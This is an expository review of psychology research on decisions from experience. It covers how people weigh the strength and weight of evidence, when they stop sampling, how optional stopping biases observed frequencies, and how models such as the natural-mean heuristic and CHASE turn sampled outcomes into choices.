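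Psychologists usually call the two components of evidence strength and weight. *Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1992) summarises work with Dale Griffin in which strength is how extreme the evidence is and weight is how credible it is. In a letter of recommendation, strength is how warm the praise is and weight is how much we can trust the writer. In a sample of draws, strength is the proportion of one outcome and weight is the number of draws.

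In the example with two possible values of p, we can measure strength as the share of 4s minus the share of 0s. Multiplying strength by weight, the number of draws, gives the number of 4s minus the number of 0s, which determines the odds. A strength of .75 over 8 draws and a strength of .6 over 10 draws both give a difference of 6, so a smaller sample can justify as much confidence as a larger one if it is more one-sided. Griffin and Tversky proposed that people depart from this standard by paying too much attention to strength and too little to weight.

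Keynes was unsure how much the weight of evidence matters in practice. It seems sensible to gather more information before acting, but at some point more isn't worth the trouble, and Keynes saw no obvious principle for deciding when to stop.

### Where the argument depends on assumptions

The figure of .90 after seven 4s depends partly on the learner's prior, or what they believed before drawing. Ostwald and colleagues mention another common prior for representing ignorance, which counts as half an imaginary draw of each outcome instead of one. With that prior, the probability that the gamble is better is .33 at the start and .96 after seven 4s. With two imaginary draws of each outcome, it is .16 at the start and .76 after seven 4s. There is no obvious way to tell which of the three learners is right, but their probabilities get closer with more draws. After eighty 4s in a hundred draws,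 all three are between .83 and .88.

This makes it hard to call a participant overconfident after a few draws. Someone who is 95% sure after seven 4s is more confident than one ideal learner should be, but about as confident as another.

The calculations assume that the learner knows the gamble can pay only 4 or 0. Ostwald and colleagues explicitly make the same assumption. But a participant who has drawn only 4s in seven draws may not know that 0 is possible.

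They might reasonably suspect that the button always pays 4. If they gave this a probability of one half at the start and spread the rest evenly over the possible values of p, they would be 99% sure after seven 4s that this button is better than a sure 3. A single 0 would then lower this to 70%, the same as for the learner who never had the suspicion. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) covers the general case, in which one failure after a long run of successes rules out certain success but only slightly lowers the probability of success on the next trial. After seven 4s and a 0, the probability of another 4 is still .8.

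Missing an outcome also makes the formula σ/√n misleading, because a person who doesn't know σ has to estimate it from the same draws. For people who see only 0s in seven draws from the gamble for 32, the formula gives 0/√7 = 0, which would mean complete certainty that the average is 0, when it is really 3.2. Seeing a 32 would have raised both their estimate of the average and their uncertainty about it.

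If p is exactly .75, the two options are equally good, and no number of draws can show that one is better. The ideal learner's confidence in the option it favours averages .66 after one draw and .75 after seven. The average stays at about .75 even with very large samples, because the probability the learner assigns to the gamble being better is then about equally likely to end up anywhere between 0 and 1. Weber and colleagues' card decks had equal expected values, so even an ideal learner could not have found a better deck by drawing more cards.

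Small differences in expected value cause a similar problem. When p = .8, the gamble is worth only 0.2 more than the sure 3, and a learner who sees a 4 on 80% of draws needs about 210 draws to be 95% sure that the gamble is better. Few participants draw close to that many times.

More evidence can even strengthen a false belief for a while. Hart and Rinott show that this can happen when the truth lies close to the false hypothesis. For example, if the gamble's p is .7, the sure 3 is better, but the learner starts out thinking that a p this high is unlikely, and most draws are 4s. The average probability they give to the gamble being better rises from .25 to .33 after one draw and .36 after seven. It falls to .20 after a hundred draws and approaches zero with enough draws.

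The ideal learner remembers and uses every draw. Someone who remembers only the last seven has only as much information as someone who drew seven times, however many times they drew. If they know their memory is limited in this way, their confidence shouldn't keep rising after the seventh draw.

### Few draws and imprecise averaging

Even someone who remembers every payoff has to combine them into an average, and may do so imprecisely. Olschewski and Scheibehenne call the resulting uncertainty Thurstonian, after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. They distinguish it from the uncertainty that comes from having few draws, which they call Brunswikian, after the psychologist Egon Brunswik. Brunswikian uncertainty is measured by σ/√n and would affect a computer as much as a person. Thurstonian uncertainty comes from mental arithmetic, so a person who wrote the numbers down and used a calculator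 would not have it.

Their experiments separate the two. Participants saw 4, 6, 16 or 24 numbers, one at a time, and estimated the average of the distribution they came from, which had a standard deviation of 5, 10, 20 or 40. Four numbers with a standard deviation of 5 give a standard error (σ/√n) of 2.5, and so do sixteen numbers with a standard deviation of 10. An ideal learner should be equally sure of both estimates, so if people are less accurate with the sixteen numbers, the extra error must come from how they process them.

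Olschewski and Scheibehenne also chose sequences whose averages were within 0.49 of the true average, so a participant couldn't be far off just because of an unlucky sample. Participants' estimates were still imprecise, and worse when the numbers were more spread out.

Suppose σ is 10 and a person's mental averaging adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 2. Extra draws reduce the sampling error but not the averaging error, so the total standard deviation after n draws is √(σ²/n + 2²). This is 3.2 after 16 draws and 2.4 after 64, compared with 2.5 and 1.25 without the averaging error. Quadrupling the draws therefore no longer halves the uncertainty, and no number of draws can bring it below 2.

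The averaging error may also grow with the number of draws, since long sequences are harder to keep track of. Olschewski and Scheibehenne expected this growth. If the error grows fast enough, an extra draw adds more error than its information removes, and a person could be right to feel less sure of an average after a long sequence than after a short one.

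## How people decide when to stop sampling

Most people in the sampling paradigm stop early, although each draw takes only a few seconds. In five studies that followed the Haifa experiment, the typical participant drew between 9 and 19 times per problem, or about seven times from each option. Hertwig and Pleskac mention one exception, an experiment in Basel with payoffs ten times higher, where the median was 33 draws. They admit that calling the usual samples "small" is somewhat arbitrary, but they think the word fits because drawing is so quick and the samples misrepresent rare outcomes so noticeably.

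### What affects how long people sample

Sampling takes time that participants could spend on something else, and at the usual stakes they have little to gain from it. In the Haifa problems, picking the option with the lower expected value cost a student less than half a cent on average. The Basel students drew three times as many samples when each point paid ten times as much, as we would expect if people weigh their time against the money.

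Wulff and colleagues list other influences on search length reported in earlier studies. Each row of the table compares the typical number of draws per problem for two groups of people or two kinds of problem. The studies used different problems, so only numbers within the same row are comparable.

| First case | Second case | Draws in the first | Draws in the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs ten times higher | Usual payoffs | 33 | 11 |
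| First problem in a session | Thirtieth problem | 25.5 | 9.1 |
| 32 options | 2 options | 34 | 5 |
| Fearful participants | Happy participants | 45 | 28 |
| Good with numbers | Less good with numbers | 23 | 15 |
| Aiming for the long run | Aiming for the short run | 34 | 23 |
| Competing with others | Choosing alone | 1 | 18 |

People drew more samples in total with 32 options than with two, but only about one per option, compared with two and a half. Competition reduced sampling the most, presumably because someone who keeps sampling may lose the better option to a rival.

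In Wulff and colleagues' collection of about 40,000 free-sampling trials, people drew about two times fewer in the second half of a session than in the first. Wulff and colleagues suspect that participants become more efficient, perhaps because they learn what the problems usually look like.

People also drew between one and two times more when a problem involved losses. Lejarraga, Hertwig and Gonzalez (2012), in *How choice ecology influences search in decisions from experience*, had already compared pairs of problems that differed only in whether the amounts were gains or losses. People sampled more in the loss version in 12 of 15 pairs, and the average difference across all 15 was 2.5 draws, or 25%. Losses raise people's heart rate and widen their pupils even when their choices show no special aversion to losses, and Lejarraga and colleagues think that search may follow this bodily reaction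 more closely than the final choice does.

The evidence that memory limits sampling is weaker. Someone who can keep only about seven outcomes in mind has little reason to collect more, so limited short-term memory could lead people to stop sampling. Rakow, Demes and Newell found that people with a longer memory span drew more samples (r = .38). Later studies found correlations of .04, −.19, .13 and .19, and the last three did not differ reliably from zero.

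It's hard to tell whether variable payoffs make people sample more. People who see an option's payoffs vary tend to draw more, but they may also see variation because they drew more, since a long search is more likely to turn up a rare outcome. Lejarraga and colleagues tried to get around this by comparing the two options within the same person, and found that most people drew more from an option that had varied than from one that hadn't. But someone who happens to draw more from one option is also more likely to see it vary. Wulff and colleagues used the options' true variability instead, and found no detectable effect on search length in their collection.

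### Choices that feel easy

Hertwig and Pleskac also suggest that the amplification effect may lead people to stop sampling, because a small sample can make the choice feel easy. In the terms of the previous section, a large difference between the observed averages is strong evidence, and people may accept it even if it has little weight. They compare this to the economist Herbert Simon's idea of an aspiration level, where a person stops searching as soon as something is good enough.

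People can't be deciding when to stop based only on the strength of the evidence, meaning the difference between the options' sample averages. That difference is largest, on average, after one or two draws from each option, but people usually continue to about seven from each.

Hertwig and Pleskac tested the idea with 265 students at Michigan State University, who each made 12 choices and rated their difficulty from 1 (extremely easy) to 6 (extremely difficult). One group sampled, a second read the true probabilities, and a third read yoked descriptions, which are written summaries of the frequencies that another participant observed while sampling. The median rating was 3 for people who read the true probabilities, 2 for the samplers and 1 for people who read the summaries. Among the samplers, the median was 2 for those who drew 12 times or fewer and 3 for those who drew more.

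Among samplers, the correlation between the number of draws and the difficulty of the choice was only .09. It was .37 among people who read the summaries but drew nothing themselves. Hertwig and Pleskac conclude that long searches make choices harder by shrinking the observed difference between the options, rather than through the effort of searching.

If easy choices end searches early, people should also draw fewer samples when the options' true expected values are further apart. Wulff and colleagues found only weak evidence of this. For each standard deviation increase in the difference between expected values, people drew 0.3 fewer samples in risky-risky problems but about one more in risky-safe problems. Ease is probably one of several reasons people stop sampling, and Hertwig and Pleskac claim no more than that.

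### Benefits that level off and costs that grow

To combine these influences, Hertwig and Pleskac borrow a principle from Coombs and Avrunin's work on preferences: "Good things satiate and bad things escalate."

Sampling more makes choices more accurate, but the gains shrink quickly. Hertwig and Pleskac calculated that someone who always takes the option with the higher sample average would pick the better of two randomly generated gambles about 60% of the time after one draw from each, 78% after five and 81% after seven. Going from ten draws to twenty adds only 2 percentage points. Sampling also has drawbacks, such as the time it takes and the effort of remembering outcomes, which are small at first but may grow faster and faster as people keep sampling.

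Let B(n) be the benefit of n draws and C(n) their cost. Another draw is worth making as long as it adds more to B than to C. Each draw adds less benefit than the one before and the same or greater cost, so eventually a draw adds more cost than benefit, and so does every draw after it. B(n) − C(n) therefore rises to a single peak and then falls. The best number of draws is the one at that peak.

The accuracy figures show roughly where the peak might be. An extra draw from each gamble raises accuracy by an average of 4.5 percentage points between one and five draws, 1.5 between five and seven, and 0.2 between ten and twenty. A participant who thinks an extra pair of draws is worth the trouble only if it adds at least one percentage point should stop between six and twelve draws per gamble. If the stakes are ten times higher, a tenth of a point is enough, so even going from ten draws to twenty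 is worthwhile.

The exact peak depends on a person's costs, how much a correct choice is worth to them and, as Ostwald and colleagues show, what they believed before they started. Hertwig and Pleskac suggest that time pressure should shorten searches and higher payoffs should lengthen them. They also expect people to search longer if they have to say how certain they are of their choice, so asking about confidence may change how much people sample.

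This account is flexible, because almost any search length is best for some combination of costs and benefits. It also treats all draws alike and leaves out what people are trying to learn from them.

### What people try to find out

Spektor and Wulff (2024), in *Predecisional information search adaptively reduces three types of uncertainty*, examined this one draw at a time. They used the 55 free-sampling data sets that Wulff and colleagues had collected, with 2,638 people and 1,065,753 draws, and treated each draw as a decision about which option to sample. They distinguish three things that a participant may be uncertain about:

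- Structural uncertainty means not knowing which outcomes an option can produce.
- Estimation uncertainty means not knowing an option's average payoff precisely.
- Computational uncertainty comes from the risk of making mistakes in one's own calculations.

To separate structural from estimation uncertainty, Spektor and Wulff used a Bayesian learner, like the one in the previous section, with a prior expectation about payoffs. Apart from a correction that matters only in small samples, the learner's uncertainty about an option's average payoff is:

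uncertainty = σₙ²/κₙ + δ

Here σₙ² is the learner's current estimate of how much the payoffs vary, and κₙ is the number of draws plus one, because the learner's prior expectation counts as one extra draw. The ratio σₙ²/κₙ measures estimation uncertainty and tends to shrink as draws accumulate. The term δ stands for structural uncertainty. It equals 10¹⁰ until the participant has seen all of the option's outcomes, and 0 after that.

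This gives three possible rules for choosing the next draw. People could sample the option that looks better so far (value-driven search), the option with the larger σₙ²/κₙ (estimation-driven search), or the option with the larger total, usually the one with an undiscovered outcome (discovery-driven search). Someone drawing at random would agree with each rule about half the time.

Participants' draws agreed with value-driven search 51.5% of the time, with estimation-driven search 58.6% and with discovery-driven search 62.9%. The estimation and discovery rules make the same prediction for 82.6% of draws, and where they differ, people followed discovery 62.4% of the time. Spektor and Wulff classified 47.5% of individuals as mainly following discovery, 14.7% estimation and 5.4% value. The other 32.4% didn't follow any of the rules more often than chance.

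Oddly, people search for missing outcomes even though nobody tells them how many there are. The δ in the formula is based on the true number, which only the researchers know. When people had seen both outcomes of one gamble but only one outcome of another, 73.5% of their draws fitted discovery-driven search. They didn't search this way when the other option was a sure payoff with nothing left to discover.

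Spektor and Wulff consider three ways people might know how many outcomes a problem has. Some instructions state the number. In one experiment, people who were told it followed discovery-driven search 7.7 percentage points more often in the first three problems, but the difference almost disappeared over all 60. People also learn from earlier problems. After 154 participants first saw four different outcomes in a problem, the share of their draws that fitted discovery-driven search when a fourth outcome might be missing rose from 55% to 66%.

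A third clue is a choice that looks suspiciously easy. Researchers usually build problems with nearly equal expected values, so a participant who sees only 0s on one button and an occasional 3 on the other may suspect that there are outcomes they haven't seen. A large difference between the options is then a reason to continue, which is the opposite of what Hertwig and Pleskac suggest. Both accounts could be right, for different people or for the same person before and after learning what the experiment is like.

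### What happens at the end of a search

Spektor and Wulff tested whether people stop when they have little left to learn by checking whether the combined uncertainty of the two options was at its lowest when the search ended. It was at its lowest in 79.4% of cases when they counted only estimation uncertainty, and in 90.6% when they also included uncertainty about undiscovered outcomes.

The two measures can disagree when a search ends with a surprise. If a participant sees a 0 after a run of 4s, the payoffs look more variable and estimation uncertainty can go up. But the participant has also now seen every outcome, so the huge δ disappears and the total goes down. We would expect the higher figure for the total if some people stop at that moment.

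The percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because most draws reduce uncertainty whatever the participant is trying to do. Even someone who stopped for an unrelated reason, such as a phone call, would usually stop when their uncertainty was at its lowest so far.

Most people kept sampling after they had seen every outcome. In problems with two gambles of two outcomes each, 38% of all draws came after the participant had discovered the fourth and last outcome. Spektor and Wulff take this as a sign that people usually go on to estimate the gambles' averages.

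Some people seem to decide in advance how many samples to draw. Spektor and Wulff looked at the last digit of every sample size of 11 or more. If people had a constant probability of stopping after each draw, totals ending in 1 would be about twice as common as totals ending in 0, since a search that reaches 20 must first pass 11. Instead, 0 was the most common last digit, at 11.7%, and totals ending in an odd digit were on average rarer than those ending in the next even digit.

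When the total number of draws ended in 0, people also split them evenly between the two options in 43.8% of cases, compared with 23.1% for other even totals and the 14.6% expected if they had divided their draws at random. Spektor and Wulff interpret this as a way of reducing computational uncertainty. Frequencies are easy to work out with ten draws, and after ten draws from each option a person can compare the summed outcomes.

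### Optional stopping

Wulff and colleagues distinguish three ways a search can end. In fixed stopping, the number of draws is set beforehand. In random stopping, people stop at an arbitrary moment unrelated to the draws. In optional stopping, people use what they have seen to decide whether to continue. Only optional stopping affects which outcomes the final sample is likely to contain.

For example, suppose someone draws from the gamble that pays 32 with probability .1 and stops the first time they see a 32. If this takes n draws, they have observed a frequency of 1/n. The average frequency over many such people is:

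Σ (1/n) × .9ⁿ⁻¹ × .1 = (.1/.9) × ln 10 = .26

The true probability is .1, and the average observed frequency would also have been .1 if these people had fixed the number of draws in advance. Stopping at the first 32 makes the 32 look, on average, more than two and a half times as common as it is. Spektor and Wulff compare this to researchers who keep collecting data until they get a significant result, and so report too many effects that don't exist.

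Their data show signs of this kind of stopping. They plotted how often the rarest outcome in a problem appeared at each stage of a search and compared it with simulated searches of the same lengths that ended regardless of the outcomes. The rarest outcome appeared clearly more often near the end of the real searches. People usually discover that outcome last, so this is what would happen if some of them stopped as soon as they had seen every outcome. Even if only one person in ten stopped at the first 32 and everyone else used a fixed number of draws, the last draw would be a 32 in 19% of searches instead of 10%.

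Stopping on discovery can't explain the Haifa samples, in which 49 of 50 students saw a 0 that had a probability of .2 less often than expected. Stopping when the choice looks easy might explain them, because someone who has seen only 4s on one button and only 3s on the other may feel ready to choose before the first 0 turns up.

Optional stopping could also make late draws appear to matter more than early ones. When people sampled freely, the later half of their draws predicted their choice better than the earlier half, by 4 to 8 percentage points depending on how Wulff and colleagues divided the draws. They found no such difference in the 21 data sets where the experimenter set the number of draws. They then simulated two kinds of participant, one who tends to stop when the options look far apart and one who tends to stop after seeing all the expected outcomes. Later draws predicted choice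 better in both simulations, although neither kind of participant gave extra weight to recent draws. Real people may still give recent draws extra weight, because those who must decide after each draw whether to continue may evaluate the options as they go.

### When confidence determines the sample size

People who follow the instruction to draw until they feel confident enough use confidence to decide how much evidence to collect. This creates a selection problem, because people who drew a lot and people who drew little stopped for different reasons. Comparing them doesn't necessarily show how a person's confidence changes with each draw.

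Consider two problems in which a participant chooses between a sure 2 and a button that pays 4 or nothing. The easy problem uses the button from the previous section, which pays 4 on either 80% or 20% of draws. Each 4 multiplies the odds in the button's favour by 4, and each 0 divides them by 4. In the hard problem, the button pays 4 on either 60% or 40% of draws, so each draw changes the odds by a factor of only .6/.4 = 1.5. In both problems, the participant knows that the two percentages are equally likely before the first draw.

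If an experimenter sets the number of draws, an ideal learner's average confidence in the option that looks better goes up with sample size in both problems:

| Draws | Easy problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% |
| 3 | 90% | 65% |
| 7 | 97% | 71% |
| 31 | over 99% | 87% |

Now suppose people draw freely and stop as soon as they are at least 94% sure. In the easy problem they can stop when the numbers of 4s and 0s they have seen differ by two, because the odds are then 4² = 16 to 1, a confidence of 94.1%. In the hard problem the difference has to reach seven, where the odds are 1.5⁷ ≈ 17 to 1 and the confidence is 94.5%. On average, this takes about three draws in the easy problem and 31 in the hard one.

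People in the hard problem see ten times as much evidence as people in the easy problem but end up no more confident. Every participant's confidence rises from 50% to about 94% during sampling, but final confidence does not depend on the number of draws. This is true even within the easy problem, where a lucky participant stops after two draws and an unlucky one after eight, both at 94.1% confidence.

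The relation between number of draws and confidence becomes negative if people also run out of patience. Suppose everyone stops after at most seven draws. Almost everyone with the easy problem has reached 94% confidence by then, usually after two or four draws. People with the hard problem need at least seven draws to get there, and their average confidence when they stop is 71%. People who drew more are therefore less sure, although more draws would have made any of them surer on average.

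Some theories of choice include a rule like this. In CHASE, a model of sampling that Wulff, Markant and colleagues outline in *Supplementary Material for Adaptive Exploration*, people can stop when their preference for one option passes a threshold. In the model in *Boundedly rational expected utility theory*, a person deliberates until they reach a desired level of confidence, which they may lower as deliberation continues. Lowering it would have much the same effect as running out of patience, because the longest searches would end at the lowest confidence.

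Differences between people can push the relation between sample size and confidence in the other direction. Someone who wants to be 94% sure will draw more samples than someone who is happy with 80%, and will end up more confident. Comparing people therefore mixes the effect of their standards with the effect of the evidence.

The selection problem also affects Hertwig and Pleskac's finding that people who drew less found their choices easier. Small samples may have made the choices easier, as the researchers propose, or people may have stopped early because the choices were already easy. The yoked descriptions remove the effort of sampling but can't distinguish these explanations, because each description summarizes a sample that ended when the person drawing it was ready to stop.

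In *Control over sampling boosts numerical evidence processing in human decisions from experience*, Appelhoff, Hertwig and Spitzer (2022) let half of their 40 participants stop whenever they liked, up to a limit of 19 draws. These participants made 8.6 draws on average, while the other half had to make 12. People who can stop freely may do so when one option happens to be far ahead, so the researchers didn't compare the two groups directly. Instead, each participant also watched replays of recorded draws, either their own or someone else's, and chose again.

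People who had been free to stop chose the option with the higher observed average more often when they did the sampling than when they watched replays. People who had to make 12 draws did no better when sampling than when watching, even though they could decide which option to draw from. Setting the number of draws is the simplest way to keep confidence from determining sample size, but people seem to use the numbers better when they can decide when to stop.

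## How sampled outcomes become a choice

A participant who stops sampling has seen a string of numbers from each button and has to use them to make one choice. Researchers can't observe how participants do this, so they propose strategies that people might use, work out which option each strategy would lead to given the draws a participant saw, and count how often the participant chose that option.

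Suppose a participant alternates between a button that pays 32 with probability .1 and a button that always pays 3, drawing ten times from each. The gamble pays 32 on the seventh draw and 0 on the other nine. This sample can distinguish most of the strategies.

### Averaging the draws

The natural-mean heuristic is a simple rule for deciding. A person averages the outcomes drawn from each button and chooses the button with the higher average. The gamble's average is 32/10 = 3.2 and the other button's is 30/10 = 3, so the person chooses the gamble.

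This always gives the same answer as calculating expected values from the observed frequencies (.1 × 32 + .9 × 0 is also 3.2), but the steps are easier. The person needs only a running total and a count for each button, not the frequency of each outcome. If they have drawn equally often from both buttons, as people did in 20% to 33% of trials in the three Basel studies, the totals alone are enough.

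A person could also adjust an average after every draw. Hau and colleagues include a version of this, the value-updating model, in their 2008 article:

new value = (1 − v) × old value + v × latest outcome, where v = (1/t)ʷ

Here t is the number of draws from that button so far. The result is the ordinary average if w is 1, and later draws count for more if w is below 1. With w = .75, which fitted the Haifa choices best, the gamble in our example would be worth 5.7 if the 32 came last and 1.0 if it came first, although its average is 3.2 either way.

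### Fifteen strategies compared

Hau and colleagues compared the natural-mean heuristic with 14 other strategies. They fitted the strategies with adjustable parameters to the 2004 Haifa data, then predicted 732 choices from the Basel studies using the draws each participant had seen. The table shows some of the more successful strategies. The two-stage model, which applies prospect theory to observed frequencies, appears once with parameters fitted to the Haifa choices and once with Tversky and Kahneman's parameters for described lotteries.

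| Strategy | What the person compares | Choice in the example | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximax | The best outcome seen on each button | Gamble | 69% |
| Two-stage model, Haifa parameters | Weighted values | Sure 3 | 69% |
| Natural mean | Averages | Gamble | 68% |
| Lexicographic | The most frequent outcome on each button | Sure 3 | 68% |
| Priority heuristic | Worst outcomes, then how often they occurred, then best outcomes | Gamble | 67% |
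| Value-updating model | Averages that favour later draws | Depends on the order | 66% |
| Two-stage model, description parameters | Weighted values | Gamble | 66% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so none of these strategies describes people's choices very well. The differences between them are also too small to show which is best. Yet the top two, maximax and the fitted two-stage model, made the same prediction for only about 70% of choices. Hau and colleagues suggest that there may be no one strategy that best describes everyone, and that maximax may suit people who like risk.

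Small samples help explain why such different rules do about equally well. In the low-stakes Basel study, half the samples lacked the rare outcome. Someone who has seen only 0s from a gamble and only 3s from the other button will choose the 3 under every rule in the table.

The natural-mean heuristic therefore predicts choices about as well as any other model in the comparison, and it has no parameters to adjust. This does not show how people reach those choices, and Hau and colleagues say they did not test whether participants add up their outcomes and divide by the number of draws.

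### Counting rounds

A person can also use round-by-round comparison. Each round pairs one draw from each button, and the person takes the button with the higher outcome in more rounds. In the example, the sure 3 is higher than the other button's 0 in nine rounds and lower than its 32 in one, so the person takes the sure 3.

Averaging and counting wins use the same ten differences. The sure 3 is ahead by 3 points in nine rounds, or 27 points altogether, and the gamble is ahead by 29 points in one. Someone who averages adds up these differences and finds the gamble 2 points ahead over ten rounds. Someone who counts wins ignores their sizes and finds the sure 3 ahead, nine rounds to one.

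With ten draws per button, the two strategies would lead to very different choices. Averaging favours the gamble for 32 whenever at least one 32 turns up, which happens in 65% of samples. Counting favours it only if the 32 turns up at least six times, which happens in about one sample in 7,000. Averaging favours a gamble that pays 4 with probability .8 over a sure 3 in 68% of samples, and counting does so in 97%. The samplers in Haifa, who took slightly fewer draws, chose the gamble for 32 20% of the time and the gamble for 4 88% of the time. Both figures lie between the rates the two strategies would produce.

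A round can include several draws from each button, and a person who samples this way can compare the averages within each round. If our participant had drawn in blocks of two, the gamble would have won the round with the 32, by an average of 16 to 3, and lost the other four. With blocks of five, it would have won one round by 6.4 to 3 and lost the other. With a single block of ten, it would have won the only round by 3.2 to 3, so counting rounds would give the same answer as averaging all the draws.

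### Switching between the buttons

Since the length of a round depends on how often people switch, Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig proposed in 2010 that people who switch often tend to compare the options round by round, while people who stay on one button for a long time tend to compare averages. They pooled data from four studies and found that, when the two strategies would lead to different choices, frequent switchers were more likely to choose the option that had won more rounds.

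Soo and Rottman (2018), in *Switch rates do not influence weighting of rare events*, point out that this finding rests on few choices. Only 104 of the 1,818 choices in the pooled data were usable, because the participant had to have seen the rare outcome and the strategies had to disagree. Hills and Hertwig had also reported that frequent switchers underweighted rare outcomes more, but the link was no longer significant in the correction they published in 2017, after an error came to light.

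Soo and Rottman then ran four studies. In the first, 100 people drew 20 times from each button, either in two blocks or by alternating on every draw. Everyone saw the rare outcomes. People who alternated made choices consistent with underweighting 51% of the time, compared with 46% for those who drew in blocks, but the difference was not reliable. In the second study, 500 people chose between a .1 chance of 32 and a sure 3 after 40 draws, with 3, 20 or 37 required switches between buttons. When the two strategies disagreed, participants' choices matched round-by-round comparison 57%, 38% and 43% of the time, respectively. These differences weren't reliable either, and the group that switched least had the highest figure, contrary to the prediction.

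In the other two studies, people could search as they liked. Soo and Rottman estimated how often someone who never switches and someone who always switches would follow the rounds. The estimates were 34% and 46% in one study and 31% and 38% in the other, compared with 35% and 77% when they analysed the 2010 data in the same way. Both new results are in the direction Hills and Hertwig predicted, but the effects are small and could be due to chance. Whether people stopped right after a rare outcome mattered more, and those who did tended to choose as if they overweighted it.

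### Simulated strategies

Real participants choose their own way of searching, so it is hard to tell what switching does by itself. Hof, Zilker and Pachur (2025), in *How sampling strategies shape experience-based risky choice*, simulated it instead. Each simulated strategy has three parts:

- a search rule, which is the probability of switching after each draw (.1, .4, .7 or 1)
- a comparison rule, either totals or rounds won
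- a stopping rule, which is how far ahead one option must be before the search ends and the person takes it (three levels)

This gives 24 strategies. Hof and colleagues ran each of them 300 times on 60 problems that paired a gamble with a sure payoff. The expected values of the two options always differed by 6 points, and the gamble's was higher in half the problems.

The first comparison rule uses totals because averages don't work well with this kind of stopping rule. As someone draws more, the difference between the averages settles near the true difference, which may be too small to trigger a stop, while the difference between the totals keeps growing. But totals favour whichever option the person has drawn from more often. The lowest stopping level for totals is a lead of 100 points, so a person who starts on a button that always gives 50 points would stop after two draws and choose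 it without trying the other button.

Frequent switching helped people who compared totals because it kept the number of draws from the two options about equal. When their switching probability was .1, they did little better than chance at picking the option with the higher expected value. Frequent switching made choices worse for people who counted rounds. Their rounds were short, so most didn't include the rare outcome, and the option that was usually better won even if its average was lower.

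Counting rounds also produced the samplers' typical attitudes to risk. The simulated people avoided gambles with an attractive rare outcome and sought gambles with an unattractive one, and both tendencies were stronger with more switching. When Hof and colleagues fit prospect theory to these choices, the simulated people appeared to underweight rare outcomes, although none of them misjudged or distorted a probability.

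Hof and colleagues also tested the two comparison rules on 5,627 real choices by 1,877 people, taken from Wulff and colleagues' collection. Comparing totals predicted 72.0% of the choices, and comparing rounds predicted 67.7%. Totals did better because they produced fewer ties, which left the rule without a prediction in 1.5% of trials, compared with 12% for rounds. The two rules made opposite predictions in 18% of trials, and in those trials rounds were right slightly more often than totals (10% of all trials compared with 8%).

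In those 18% of trials, people who switched less were more likely to follow the rounds, the opposite of what Hills and Hertwig found. Hof and colleagues suggest that people may pair each comparison rule with the way of switching that makes it work best. But the result may partly reflect their use of totals, since Hills and Hertwig had compared averages. Suppose someone draws three 4s from one button, switches once, and draws ten 3s from the other. The totals, 12 and 30, favour the 3s, but the averages, 4 and 3, favour the 4s, as does the single round. If this person takes the 4s, Hof and colleagues would count them as following the rounds, although they may have compared averages.

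### CHASE: preference that builds up draw by draw

The strategies that Hau and colleagues compared take the sample as given. CHASE (Choice from Accumulated Samples of Experience) models both the choice and the number of draws. In the version in Wulff and colleagues' supplementary material, a person's preference P starts near 0. It rises with each favourable outcome from one option, here the gamble, and falls with each favourable outcome from the other.

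1. The person values the outcome x as u(x) = xᵅ if it is a gain and −λ|x|ᵅ if it is a loss. This has the shape of prospect theory's value function, with α controlling how much it flattens and λ how much steeper it is for losses.
2. The person gives the outcome an attention weight, ω(x), which depends on how it ranks among the option's possible outcomes.
3. The weighted value ω(x) · u(x) is added to P if the draw came from the gamble and subtracted if it came from the other option.
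4. The person either draws again or stops and chooses.

A person can stop sampling in two ways. With a preference threshold, they stop as soon as P reaches θ or −θ, and take the gamble at θ or the other option at −θ. With a planned sample size, they decide the number of draws in advance and take whichever option P favours after the last one.

The stopping rule alone can change the choice. If every outcome in our ten pairs of draws counts at face value with a weight of 1, P falls by 3 with each pair until it reaches −18 after six pairs. The seventh pair includes the 32 and raises P to +11, and the last three pairs bring it down to +2. A person who planned ten draws from each button therefore takes the gamble, while a person with a threshold of 15 stops after five pairs, when P is −15, and takes the sure 3 without seeing the 32.

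The attention weights have the same effect as decision weights in prospect theory. The attention weight for a gamble's better outcome is W(p)/p, where p is the outcome's probability and W(p) is its decision weight. If the decision weight for a probability of .1 is .04, the attention weight is .4, and each 32 adds only 12.8 to P. Over many draws, the gamble adds an average of .1 × 12.8 = 1.28 per draw, which equals .04 × 32. After ten pairs of draws, P is then 12.8 − 30 = −17.2, so even the person who planned ten draws from each button takes the sure 3.

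To fit the model to data, Markant, Pleskac and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling choice and search in decisions from experience*, use a simpler version in which each draw moves the preference by one step or leaves it unchanged. The direction depends on the drift:

d = (V₁ − V₂) / (2σ)

V₁ and V₂ are the average subjective values of the two options, and σ² is the sum of their variances. If s is the probability that a draw leaves the preference unchanged, the preference moves one step towards option 1 with probability (1 − s)(1 + d)/2 and one step towards option 2 with probability (1 − s)(1 − d)/2.

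Take the choice between 4 with probability .8 and a sure 3, with no distortion of amounts or probabilities. The difference in value is 0.2 and σ is 1.6, so d = 0.2/3.2 = .0625, a weak pull towards the gamble. For a preference that starts at 0, the probability of reaching the gamble's threshold first is:

1 / (1 + ((1 − d)/(1 + d))^θ)

With a threshold of 3 steps, the chance of choosing the better option is 59%, and if half the draws change nothing, the search takes about 18 draws on average. With a threshold of 5 steps, the chance is 65% and the search takes about 49 draws. More careful people choose the better option more often but search much longer. Higher variance weakens the drift, which is how Markant and colleagues explain why people search longer when payoffs vary a lot.

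They first tested the model on the Technion Prediction Tournament, a contest in which researchers fitted models to choices in 60 problems and then predicted choices in 60 new ones. CHASE correctly predicted the majority choice in 90% of the new problems, compared with 83% for the winning model. Its predictions of the exact choice proportions correlated slightly less well with the data (r = .68) than those of the top models. *Instance-Based Learning* (Gonzalez and Dutt, 2011) describes the winning model as an average of four rules with 40 adjustable parameters. CHASE had five parameters and fitted sample sizes as well as choices.

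The model fit the tournament data best with a threshold of 2 steps and a weight of about .04 for a probability of .1. Markant and colleagues gave the model the true probabilities, not each participant's draws, so the low weight also reflects participants who never saw the rare outcome. It therefore doesn't show that people who saw the outcome gave it too little weight. When Hau and colleagues fitted the two-stage model to observed frequencies, the weights were almost equal to the frequencies.

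Markant and colleagues also fitted the two Basel studies that differed in stakes. The best-fitting threshold was 3 steps at low stakes and 5 when each point paid ten times as much, which is consistent with the idea that people want a clearer preference when more money is involved. The weighting parameters and the spread of starting points also changed between the two fits, so the threshold may not explain all of the difference in choices.

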